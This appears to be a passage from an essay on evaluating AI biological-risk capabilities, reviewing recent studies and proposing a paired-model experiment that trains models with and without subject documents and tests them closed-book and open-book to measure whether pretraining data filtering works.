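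Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that safety assessments rely too much on the idea that the need for hands-on skill protects us. They cite a Norwegian extremist who succeeded at complex chemical syntheses. The trial tested models from mid-2025, and today's are considerably stronger, so its result is better evidence about the gap between knowledge tests and practice than about present risk.

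Evaluators have begun to look beyond tests of knowledge. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) still gives WMDP-Chem scores, which range from 58.6% to 78.2% for the models it compares, but cautions that the test doesn't check whether a model can apply its knowledge to a multistep task. Its assessment of biological risk also includes a study of human participants. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* describes a similar move from asking whether a model knows biology to asking whether it expands harmful capabilities.

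### A better evaluation

A developer could combine the experiments above into one design that would be much more informative than a size curve. The developer would train models of four or more sizes on the same text, tuning the learning rate separately for each size. At every size, the developer would also train a second model on the same text, with the documents about the target subject replaced by an equal amount of other text. Medicine would be a sensible first subject because it is harmless and common enough for small models to learn.

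Each pair of twins would then answer three sets of questions:

- Documented questions, whose answers are in the removed documents.
- Altered questions, which are perturbed versions of the documented ones.
- New questions, based on results published after the training text was collected.

Models would answer every question set closed-book and open-book. The open-book passages should supply facts without stating the final answer, so that the model has to work it out. Scoring should use the cloze format where possible. Otherwise, a run with only the answer choices would show how high a model can score without reading the question, which is a more realistic baseline than the chance score of 25%.

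Here is what the main results would imply:

| Result as the models get larger | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered models improve on documented questions only, and filtered twins stay at the floor | The models recall the removed documents |
| Unfiltered models improve on all three sets, and filtered twins stay at the floor | The removed documents taught a method as well as facts |
| Both twins improve about equally on all three sets | The ability comes from the remaining text, and deleting these documents won't prevent it |
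| Filtered twins stay at the floor up to some size, then start to catch up | Larger models are using related material or documents that the filter missed |
| Filtered twins do badly closed-book but match the unfiltered ones open-book | They lack only the facts, so access to documents undoes the filtering |
| Filtered twins also do badly open-book | They lack the background needed to use the documents |

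The fourth result would be the most worrying, and the right response depends on which of its two explanations is correct. To find out, the developer could search the remaining text for the answers and train another twin with a stricter filter. If the new twin's score falls back to the floor, the old filter was missing relevant text. If the new twin still catches up, larger models are probably inferring the subject from the remaining text.

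The open-book runs also allow a simple calculation. Suppose the largest unfiltered model gets 60% of the documented questions right closed-book and its twin gets 30%, while open-book they get 90% and 85%. The gap shrinks from 30 points to 5, so the passages supply most of what the filter took away. (With scores near 100%, a small gap could just mean that the test is too easy.)

This design is expensive. The training runs for *Deep Ignorance* cost $476,000 in computing, even though they covered only one model size, which is small by current standards. A developer could save money by training the smaller pairs first and continuing only if the gap between the models in each pair changes with size.

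The same twins would be useful in studies with people. Novices with internet access could be given the unfiltered model, the filtered one or no model. Comparing the first two groups would show how much the model's stored knowledge helps a person who can already search for documents. Neither WMDP nor the existing trials can measure this.
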